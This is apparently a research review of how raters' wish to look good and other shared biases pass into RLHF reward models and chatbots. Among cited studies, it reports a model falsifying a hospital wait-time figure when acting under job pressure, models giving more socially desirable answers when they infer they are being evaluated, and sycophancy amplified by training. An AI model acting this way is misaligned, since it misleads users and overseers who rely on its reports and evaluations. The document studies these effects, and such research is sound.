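They looked for both problems in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They searched for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

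| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

In PRISM, the typical rater was inconsistent more than half the time, but only a fifth of all pairs were inconsistent. This is possible because raters supplied different numbers of pairs.

The figure for PluriHarms probably overstates the problem, because only three of its seven pairs of prompts meant the same thing. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, so a rater might have had good reason to give different scores. For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the same request in different words at 0.

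In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated identical answers inconsistently. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled view. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

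Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, while those on value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. This difference follows largely from their definitions, since they reserve "non-attitude" for content that gives people no plausible basis for a preference. Their evidence on moral questions therefore mostly suggests that people do have reactions, but ones that depend on the wording and the moment.

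This account and signaling are competing explanations, but both could be true of the same rater. Someone with no settled view of the Kanye answer still has to enter a number, and concern for appearances can more easily affect her choice because her own preference is weak. If she doesn't want to seem ignorant or careless, she may choose whichever number seems easiest to defend.

### The rater who is always strict

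In PluriHarms, errors from inconsistent ratings seem to skew the results instead of canceling out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

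Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more permissive, but random answers could produce the same pattern. If careful raters give a dangerous prompt 80 out of 100, someone who clicks at random will give it about 50 on average. They reply that the inconsistencies also appear among people who pass attention checks, although such people can still get bored. The 18.6% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would flip if the same number of raters were removed at random, especially when only a few people rate each prompt.

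The correlation could also arise because very strict raters have little room to be inconsistent. For example, a rater who wants to look protective might score two similar prompts at 100 and 95, while another who thinks hard about each scores them at 70 and 50. The check would flag only the second rater, even if she reported her honest view and the first privately thought both prompts were fairly harmless.

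Consistency checks look for ratings that change when they shouldn't, so they can't detect someone who adds 20 points of outrage every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation with raters who interpret a word like "helpful" in an unusual way but always apply it the same way. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters might therefore remove careless people but increase the share who act stricter than they are. Consistent raters did give higher scores in PluriHarms, but that may be because they were paying attention and noticed more harm.

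### Politics and identity

Raters can also differ consistently because of who they are. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that more conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Developers use such labels to train filters for online comments.

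Raters' identity seems to predict which ratings they give better than how consistently they give them. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of why some raters were more inconsistent than others. So a developer can't easily fix inconsistent ratings by excluding a particular group, and excluding one could make the labels more one-sided.

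Such differences alone don't show that raters are signaling, because they may reflect sincere views. A woman may rate a sexist joke as more harmful because she has had to sit through such jokes at work, and a conservative may rate it as less harmful, thinking that people take offense too easily. Either could give the same rating if nobody would see it. If raters were also showing loyalty to their group, the gap between groups should be larger when they believe their own side will see their answers than when they believe nobody will.

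## How a shared bias in answers passes into a reward model

A rater may choose an answer because she thinks it is good, because the choice makes her look good, or because her own side would approve. The data contain only her choice, not her reason for it. Premise 4 is that reward models learn any shift these motives cause in raters' choices, and that training a chatbot against such a model preserves or enlarges the shift. Most of this follows arithmetically from a simple model of how raters choose, but the size of the shift in practice does not.

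### Private value plus appearance

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is all right to stop giving money to her brother, who keeps gambling it away. Answer A says candidly that she can stop and owes him nothing more. Answer B, which sounds more proper, urges patience because family comes first. A rater privately thinks A is better advice but worries that choosing it would look cold.

Economists have modeled mixed motives like these for a long time. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, combined people's altruism and greed with their concern for reputation or self-respect. A minimal version for ratings assumes that each answer is worth

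v + λs

to the rater, where v is the answer's private value to her, s is how good choosing it makes her look, and λ is the pressure she feels to look good. The pressure need not come from an audience. A rater who has internalized a concern for her reputation has a positive λ even when she is alone.

If raters choose by v + λs, plus the usual random error, the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

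r(A) − r(B) = [v(A) − v(B)] + λ[s(A) − s(B)]

Suppose the candid answer, A, leads by 0.5 in private value, the decorous answer, B, leads by 1 in appearance, and λ is 1. Without pressure, the gap would be 0.5 and raters would choose A 62% of the time. With pressure, the gap is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and they choose A 38% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score B 0.5 higher than A.

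As Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, when all the comparisons come from one set of values, Bradley–Terry fitting recovers those values up to a constant. The values behind these choices are v + λs, so the fitting procedure is working correctly when it recovers v + λs.

Collecting more ratings narrows the estimate but doesn't remove the bias. With 100 ratings of this pair, the estimated gap would usually fall between about −0.9 and −0.1, and with 10,000 ratings, between −0.54 and −0.46. The developer becomes more confident that raters favor the decorous answer when they rate, but learns nothing about which answer they would favor without the pressure.

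### What optimization does to the gap

Developers then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores, with a brake of strength τ on how far it can drift from the model it started as. (Many papers write β for τ.) The ideal solution to this problem gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting model's probability) × exp(r/τ)

If the starting model gives the candid and the decorous answer equally often, and no others, the results are as follows.

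| | No pressure (λ = 0) | Pressure (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned gap in favor of the candid answer | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Raters choose the candid answer | 62% | 38% |
| Chatbot gives it, τ = 1 | 62% | 38% |
| Chatbot gives it, τ = 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Chatbot gives it, τ = 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At τ = 1, the chatbot gives the candid answer as often as raters chose it. At τ = 0.1, the formula multiplies the gap by ten, and the chatbot almost never gives an answer that 38% of raters chose. Optimization also turns honest majorities into near-unanimity, as the column without pressure shows. Signaling matters in this example because it changes which answer has the majority.

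Some developers get a similar effect without further training. They have the chatbot write several drafts and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. If each draft has an even chance of being candid and the reward model scores decorous ones higher, the user gets a candid answer only when every draft is candid. With ten drafts, this happens about once in 1,000 times.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this process for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Part of the paper's result applies to any property of an answer, including a decorous tone. Optimization makes a property more common if answers that have it are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. When Shapira and colleagues tested this by selecting the highest-scoring of several drafts, sycophancy rose on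 prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction.

Training does less damage if the starting model very rarely gives the less candid answers that the reward model favors. If the starting model gives the candid answer 90% of the time, training at τ = 0.1 reduces this to about 6%. If it gives that answer 99.9% of the time, the same training reduces this only to about 87%.

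A few strong objections can also outweigh many mild preferences. For example, in nine out of ten comparisons between candid and decorous answers, 60% of raters might choose the decorous answer. In the tenth, the decorous answer would get someone hurt, and only 2% choose it. Decorous answers win 54% of the votes overall, but their average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 3.89)/10, or about −0.02, so candid answers get slightly higher scores on average. Shapira and colleagues show that this average predicts the direction of the change when optimization is weak. Under strong optimization, a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse that direction.

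A real reward model also fits its data imperfectly, so it might miss a small bias. Shapira and colleagues calculated how large a bias must be to guarantee that it appears in the scores despite such errors. For example, if the actual and predicted choice probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any average bias above 0.22 on the reward scale must appear, while a smaller one might not. Reward models also sometimes pick up biases that raters don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as length and jargon had an average correlation of 0.36 with the preferences of trained models, but −0.12 with those of people.

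The example also gives the chatbot only two possible answers. A third answer could tell the user that she can stop paying and add some kind words about her brother. If raters found this answer as useful as the candid one and as presentable as the decorous one, it would score highest with or without pressure. Signaling leads the chatbot away from what raters privately prefer only when the best answer and the best-looking answer differ and no available answer combines their strengths.

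### Small effects and close calls

Nobody has measured λ for people who rate chatbot answers. The average effect of an audience on generosity, r = 0.141, can illustrate what a modest shift would do. By the standard conversion, this correlation equals 0.285 standard deviations, or about 0.52 in log-odds. Being watched may affect raters much more or much less than it affects people deciding whether to give away money.

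A shift of 0.52 moves an evenly split choice from 50% to 63%. But if 95% of raters would privately choose an answer, the same shift against it lowers this only to 92%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about as often as expected for a gap of 1.6, and a shift of 0.52 against the favored answer in such a pair would still leave it well ahead. Effects of this size therefore matter mainly when two answers are close, as they may often be on moral questions that leave people torn. After optimization at τ = 0.1, a shift of 0.52 between two otherwise evenly matched answers would lead the chatbot to give the better-looking one more than 99% of the time.

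If raters privately find two answers almost equally good, a chatbot that always gives the slightly worse one does them little harm on average. But some users may badly need the candid answer while most slightly prefer the decorous one. The small losses could also add up, because the same preference for decorum could decide thousands of close comparisons.

### When raters lean in different directions

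However strong the pressure is, the bias disappears if both answers make the rater look equally good, because s(A) − s(B) is then zero. For example, two correct explanations of a tax form may differ in clarity, but choosing either one reveals little about the rater's character.

When raters want to impress different audiences, their biases can also partly cancel out. Suppose that all raters privately prefer the candid answer by 0.5, but half think the candid answer looks better by 1 and half think the decorous one looks better by 1. With λ = 1, the first half have a gap of 1.5 and choose the candid answer 82% of the time, while the second half have a gap of −0.5 and choose it 38% of the time. Overall, raters choose the candid answer 60% of the time, which corresponds to a learned gap of about 0.4 instead of 0.5. If both halves cared three times as much about appearances (λ = 3), the learned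 gap would fall to about 0.09.

The halves don't need to be equal. In the version with a learned gap of 0.4, the candid answer stays ahead until about 72% of raters think the decorous one looks better. This supports the earlier suspicion that signals of good character, which nearly all raters want to send, are a bigger problem than signals of group loyalty.

The gap shrinks because Bradley–Terry fitting averages people's choices rather than the strength of their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this as a problem of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes a rater's identity and the audience she has in mind.

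"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Suppose that 80 wealthy users each lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20 poor users each gain 10. Mentioning the grants adds 120 points in total, but 80% of the users prefer answers without them, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

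Siththaranjan and colleagues also found conditions under which the problem goes away. If the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. But if raters share a wish to look good, the average value includes the average of λs, so even a method that recovered average values perfectly would pass on the shared bias.

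In general, no method can work out average values from comparisons alone, however many there are. Gölz and colleagues calculated how large the resulting loss can be. They put every user's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that each user makes one comparison. If users choose the better answer 99.3% of the time when two answers differ in value as much as possible, then for some populations no method will achieve more than about 40% of the best possible average value. This is a worst case, and typical losses could be much smaller.

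Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range would suggest that hidden context is affecting raters' choices. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. The predicted average scores accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for the mixture. The method can therefore reveal that raters are applying different standards, but it wouldn't reveal a bias they all share, because a shared bias creates no disagreement.

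Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport that is unrelated to appearances. A rater who expects others to favor decorous answers could exaggerate her preference for candid ones to offset their influence. Her ratings would be less sincere, but they might bring the chatbot closer to what people privately want.

### When only some raters are affected

A bias can pass into a reward model even if most raters don't have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) derived this result for bias caused by stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suspect that raters who work long hours with distressing material may start to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. The same derivation would apply to moral signaling.

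Suppose a fraction f of ratings come from affected raters, whose probability of choosing a given answer is higher by δ. The overall probability of choosing that answer then rises by f × δ. If 20% of ratings are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, an even choice moves from 50% to 53%. The learned reward gap changes by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Optimization multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(0.12/τ), which is about 3.3 at τ = 0.1. A chatbot that started from equal odds would then give that answer about 77% of the time.

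Raters who share working conditions may also make similar mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. These raters provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure, though not larger, and a developer who treats the 1,000 opinions as independent will be overconfident.

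Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these numbers as illustrations. They present the effect of stress as a hypothesis and have not measured it in any real dataset.

They also point out that a common quality check would miss the problem. Developers usually test a reward model on ratings held back from training. If these come from the same raters, they contain the same bias. In the example about the gambling brother, a reward model that favors the decorous answer correctly predicts 62% of the held-out choices. A model that had learned the raters' private values would predict the candid answer and be right only 38% of the time, so the developer would discard it.

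### What the choices cannot separate

Choices made in one setting reveal only the total, which isn't enough to estimate λs and subtract it. The learned gap of −0.5 would be the same if raters honestly preferred the decorous answer by 0.5 and didn't care how they looked.

Asking raters under two levels of pressure gives more information. Suppose the learned gap is −0.5 when raters are named and −0.1 when they are anonymous. If anonymity reduces the pressure and changes nothing else, the decorous answer must be the one that looks better, because it does better under more pressure. But any estimate of the private gap still depends on how much pressure remains when raters are anonymous.

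| Share of the pressure that remains | Private gap in favor of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| None | −0.1 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 |

The same data therefore fit raters who privately prefer the decorous answer, raters who are indifferent and raters who prefer the candid one. Adding more pairs of answers doesn't help distinguish these cases, since each pair has its own unknown values of v and s. A pair that raters privately considered equally good would help, because any gap between those answers would come entirely from appearances. If the gap were −1 with names and −0.6 without, removing names would leave 60% of the pressure. But it is hard to find out whether raters privately consider two answers equal.

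Economists face a similar problem when irrelevant details influence people's choices. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) studied pension plans in which some workers are enrolled unless they opt out. Under plausible assumptions, people who choose the same option however it is presented reveal what they prefer. To learn what everyone else prefers, researchers need to know how people's preferences relate to how easily the presentation sways them.

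For ratings, this suggests that a person who picks the candid answer even with her name attached probably prefers it. It is harder to tell what someone prefers if she picks the proper answer both with and without her name attached, since she may feel the same pressure when she is anonymous.

Evidence other than choices could also help. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who spend time on tempting content they don't value, which misleads the recommendation algorithm. In the model, users could steer the algorithm much more easily if they could also make a small extra effort, such as an additional click, to show that they weren't interested. A second source of evidence about raters would help similarly only if appearances affected it less than they affect the ratings.

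### Any behavior fits any values

The v + λs model assumes that raters try to choose the option that is worth more to them. Without an assumption like this, the problem is much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) modeled a person as a *reward function*, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all her mistakes and biases. They proved that any reward function can explain any behavior if paired with a suitable planner.

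A rater who always picks polite answers may do so because she likes them. She may prefer candid answers but care how she looks. She may also have no preference and pick polite answers by reflex, or hate them and always pick the opposite of what she wants. Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right, because she would make the same choices under all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner. The explanation that the rater acts by reflex is close to the shortest possible, since it adds almost nothing to a description of her behavior. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems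 to want and pursues it as badly as possible, also takes only a few extra symbols.

Critics reply that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it has worked very well. Somebody could also describe the universe as an empty void plus a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that predicting behavior and finding the values behind it are different tasks. An observer could predict every choice a rater will ever make and still not know which were mistakes.

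Armstrong and Mindermann claim that the sensible explanation of human behavior is more complicated than the silly ones. They support this with informal arguments, such as the large number of human biases and the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory of them. But a very long explanation can still be the shortest one available, and they themselves call the claim a conjecture. Their point about reversed explanations doesn't depend on it, and is enough to show that simplicity can't reliably tell what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

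Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient. One might be that people don't systematically work against their own goals, which would rule out the rater who hates the answers she picks. It wouldn't settle whether a rater likes decorous answers or only likes to be seen choosing them, because both raters would be pursuing their goals sensibly.

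In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated what can happen when an algorithm optimizes for behavior without separating values from weaknesses. Each day, a recommendation system picked one of 1,000 videos. Users were more likely to finish a video if it suited their tastes or used tricks that worked on them, such as cliffhangers. A system that had full information about the users and maximized completed videos got them to finish 77%, but left them worse off than if they had done something else (−2.4 on a scale where 0 means no difference). A system that picked whatever they would like best got them to finish 46% and left them better off (+3). This result is partly built into the simulation, because tricks never add any value for its users.

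For raters, the equivalent assumption would be that λs has no value and developers should remove it. A rater who cares about how she looks might disagree and say that her wish to be a decent person is one of her values. Preference data can't settle this, because she and the developers would disagree about which of her motives a chatbot should serve.

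## What has been measured in reward models and trained models

If raters favor answers that make them look good, reward models should score those answers higher than the raters' private views would justify, and chatbots should give them more often. Researchers have found many biases in both reward models and chatbots, and some seem to come from people trying to look good. But pretraining text, the developer's rules, or the reward model's own errors could also make a chatbot prim or overcautious, and few experiments can tell these causes apart.

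### Where reward models and people disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a language model rewrote answers to change one feature at a time, making them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list. For each feature, people compared the two versions of 100 answers, with three people judging each pair. Four reward models also scored both versions. Their scores differed from the choice of most judges in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those that tested vagueness or jargon.

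At least one of these preferences, the one for jargon, may have started as a slight preference in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on this data favored jargon much more strongly than the people in the experiment did. The original raters might have chosen technical answers to seem educated, or because those answers were more accurate. The second explanation is consistent with the finding that people liked jargon less once the rewriting had separated it from an answer's other qualities.

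These comparisons provide little evidence about signaling, because the people in them were raters too. Most worked through Prolific and had to justify each choice in writing, knowing that the researchers would reject careless work. If they avoided vague answers partly to look discerning, the researchers would still have counted their choices as correct, and a reward model with the same habit would have scored perfectly. To detect signaling, researchers would have to compare a reward model's choices with what people prefer in private.

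The chatbots tested favored flattery, or sycophancy, more than people or reward models did. Given pairs of answers, people chose the more flattering one about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often, though not always on the same questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The researchers also gave the reward models extra training examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. This reduced overall disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. For flattery, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favored it slightly less than people did.

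Training against a reward model can strengthen both flattery and decorum, but the two can have different sources. A user who rewards a chatbot for agreeing with him may just enjoy being right, and would enjoy it as much with nobody watching. Signaling can also work against flattery. In the hiring example, a flattering answer would support the manager's plan, while a rater worried about her reputation would choose the answer that condemns it.

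### Stereotypes and opinions

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) looked at moral content more directly in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They tested 27 models and examined five leading reward models closely. All five scored a safe answer above an unsafe one 84% to 92% of the time. They scored an action that follows a social norm above one that breaks it 88% to 95% of the time, even though the prompt didn't mention the norm.

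The five reward models did very well on questions about duties but performed close to chance on utilitarian ones. The utilitarian questions only required choosing the more pleasant of two situations, and the standard prompt hadn't made that clear. With a clearer prompt, accuracy rose from 42% to 69% for the model that had done worst. The gap may therefore not come from signaling, even though it would fit people's greater trust in those who refuse to sacrifice one person for several.

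To test for stereotypes, Ghazaryan and Dönmez had the reward models score different continuations of the same text. For example, a sentence about an Arab man might be followed by one that calls him a pacifist or one that calls him a likely terrorist. The table shows how often the reward models gave the higher score to the continuation that went against the stereotype, calculated from the published log-odds. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

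| Type of stereotype | Skywork-8B, a popular reward model | Range across the five |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36% | 33–48% |
| Profession | 42% | 39–52% |
| Race | 57% | 50–67% |
| Religion | 60% | 54–67% |
| All types together | 49% | 45–59% |

Skywork-8B looks neutral overall only because its biases cancel out. A rater who wanted to look unprejudiced should avoid sexist stereotypes as well as racist ones, yet 12 of 16 dedicated reward models clearly favored gender stereotypes and none clearly favored the opposite. Signaling could still explain this if raters are more afraid of looking racist than sexist, or don't notice the stereotype in a sentence about a female nurse. Developers may also have paid more attention to race and religion when they collected data. A reward model's pretrained model family predicted its avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than its benchmark score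 did.

Another test changed only the pronoun in sentences about people at work. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the female version higher in 65%. The five models tested had trained on partly overlapping preference data. If all raters had felt the same pressure about gender, the models should have favored the same gender.

Reward models also match some groups' opinions better than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then converted the scores into a share for each answer and compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The groups ranked in a similar order across the models, from best matched to worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to the opinions of people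 from the American South with less formal education. Instructing the models to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

Someone who expects raters to perform the opinions of educated professionals would not have predicted this. But the method has a weakness, because reward scores have no natural unit. A reward model whose scores lie close together will seem to have evenly divided opinions, so it may match whichever groups are most divided. In a second dataset, the similarity between the reward models and all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, and some of that variation could come from how the scores are spaced. The surveys are also an imperfect measure of opinion, since people may tell a pollster what sounds good. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

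### Chatbots that advise doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides better evidence that chat training changes moral answers. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes its four experiments. In the first, four chatbots and 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The chatbots were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing in the dilemmas and making the altruistic choice in the conflicts. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

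Later experiments found the same two biases with reworded dilemmas and with everyday problems from Reddit, where people showed neither. The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version preferred inaction and the answer "no", but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. So additional training doesn't always cause these biases, but something in the chat training probably did.

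Moral signaling would explain some of this, since people are less willing to sacrifice one person for several when someone is watching. A rater could also look generous by choosing an altruistic answer without giving anything up. However, the chatbots preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Signaling also wouldn't explain the bias toward "no", because a rater who wanted to seem principled would have no reason to favor a chatbot that says no when a user asks whether to report her boss and no again when she asks whether to keep quiet.

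A chatbot might instead have learned to say no because its developer trained it to decline dangerous requests. According to Dolan, Maier blames efforts to fit the model to "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". That description covers both the company's rules and people's ratings, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

Moral tests of chatbots are also fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the results. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. Cheung and colleagues did vary their wording, and the bias toward inaction remained.

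Chatbots also seem to reflect moral disagreement poorly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models gave similar judgments where most people agreed, but much less similar ones where people were divided, and they drew on a narrower set of values. Training that turns small majorities into near-unanimity could cause this even if every rater were candid.

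### Saying one thing and choosing another

Chatbots sometimes contradict their own stated values, which looks like the moral hypocrisy that Batson studied in people. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered a questionnaire about abstract values such as fairness and loyalty, and judged 68 concrete wrongs, such as copying a classmate's exam answers. Abstract values explained 17% to 38% of the variation in people's concrete judgments but at most about 10% in the models', and the value that predicted a model's judgments was often the wrong one.

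But the comparison was not quite fair, because the human data came from many people with different values, whereas the model data came from up to 200 runs of the same model. If one woman filled in both forms 200 times, her small slips on one would not necessarily predict her slips on the other. Claude also gave identical answers to all 30 questionnaire items every time the questionnaire came first, so those runs had no variation to correlate.

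*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models. Each model rated ten values, such as security and benevolence, then chose among actions that each expressed a different value in 3,000 situations from Reddit. The correlation between the models' ratings and the values expressed by their chosen actions was 0.32. For 47 people who did a shorter version, it was 0.41, so the models were only a little less consistent than people.

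The models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher, and just as closely with the average of the human choices. This suggests that part of the gap may exist simply because the option that expresses power or pleasure is usually bad advice, which almost everyone will avoid whatever they think of power or pleasure. The people and the models also had nothing to lose by choosing an action, so their choices don't show whether they would make sacrifices for their values.

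*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) came closer to testing hypocrisy. In one of its 248 scenarios, a hospital employee named Dana will keep her job if the hospital earns a bonus for average emergency-room waits under 30 minutes. The real average is 38 minutes. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct recommended reporting the true figure when asked what Dana should do, but when it had to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

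About one time in five across the scenarios that qualified for the comparison, this model took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often in matching scenarios without the pressure. The model probably acted against its judgment partly because it could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. It acted more in line with its judgment when it first thought about the stakes.

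Training after pretraining made a large difference. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 also acted against its judgment, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained model, did so too rarely for the test to detect. In OLMo-3, the gap between judgment and action was already present after the model learned to imitate sample answers, and training on preferences did not enlarge it. This is evidence that raters' choices did not cause the gap in this model, although whoever wrote the sample answers may also have wanted to look good.

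### Answers that look good

Chatbots also describe themselves rather favorably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, while people averaged 3.55 and 3.04. These scores may exaggerate GPT-5's good qualities, as a job applicant's answers might. But they may also describe its behavior fairly well, because a developer who wants a diligent, calm assistant will train for those qualities.

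Models that give better-looking answers when someone is testing them would be stronger evidence. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 shifted toward socially desirable answers when they could infer that they were being evaluated. The shift, which was larger in newer models, resembles an audience effect in people. It doesn't show where the models learned this behavior, since novels and self-help books also contain many examples of people trying to make a good impression.

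Socially desirable answers can cause problems when researchers use models to label other people's words. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label tweets and compared their labels with existing ones.

| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets labeled harmless | 32% | 5% | 7% |
| Harmless tweets labeled hateful | 24% | 60% | 53% |
| Offensive tweets labeled harmless | 73% | 31% | 26% |
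| Harmless tweets labeled offensive | 3% | 17% | 18% |
| Tweets labeled as against abortion (correct figure 67.5%) | 28% | 44% | 44% |

Zephyr rarely labeled a tweet offensive, while Mistral and Qwen labeled most of the harmless tweets as hate speech. All three classed many tweets against abortion as neutral. Adding instructions about safety and fairness didn't reliably help, and it lowered Mistral's figure for abortion from 44% to 37%. Zephyr labeled 43% of tweets as hate speech, which matched the true share only because it missed about as many hateful tweets as it wrongly flagged.

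Kotte interprets both too few and too many harmful labels as social desirability bias. A model might avoid a harsh label to seem kind, or overuse it to seem vigilant. That is possible, but an explanation that fits opposite errors is hard to refute. Small models may also be bad at recognizing sarcasm and slang. The three models differed in both pretraining and later training, and Kotte acknowledges that the audit can't show which caused the errors. All three models drifted toward neutral labels on abortion, which makes that result easier to interpret, but it comes from one topic and only 280 tweets.

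### What was there before the raters

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for a rival cause, pretraining. It discusses two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

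Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. At first, the Llama version strongly favored words about achievement, and the Gemma version favored words about relationships. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset most of it. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. They also found the same difference between Llama and Gemma in the pretrained models, before any chat training.

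Both reward models were trained on the same raters' choices, so those choices can't explain why the models differed. But training on them did affect both, raising the Gemma version's scores for words like "choice" and the Llama version's scores for words like "families". So raters influence a reward model's values without fully determining them. The experiment used fairly small models and one-word answers, and it doesn't show whether the raters' influence included any signaling.

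A model could also learn signaling in pretraining. Pretraining text consists mostly of things people published, such as books, news articles and forum posts, and contains far fewer diaries or private conversations. People who post about a politician's affair know that others will read it, and those who think the affair is nobody's business may not post at all. A model that learns to predict such text learns how people talk about right and wrong in front of others, even without human ratings.

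In the example about the gambling brother, suppose the pretrained model gives the decorous answer 80% of the time because people usually write about family that way in public. Suppose raters feel no pressure and prefer the candid answer by 0.5. Training with τ = 0.5 would reduce the share of decorous answers only to about 60%. Stronger training would reduce it further, but only if the reward model had learned the raters' preference correctly. Reward models usually start from pretrained models too.

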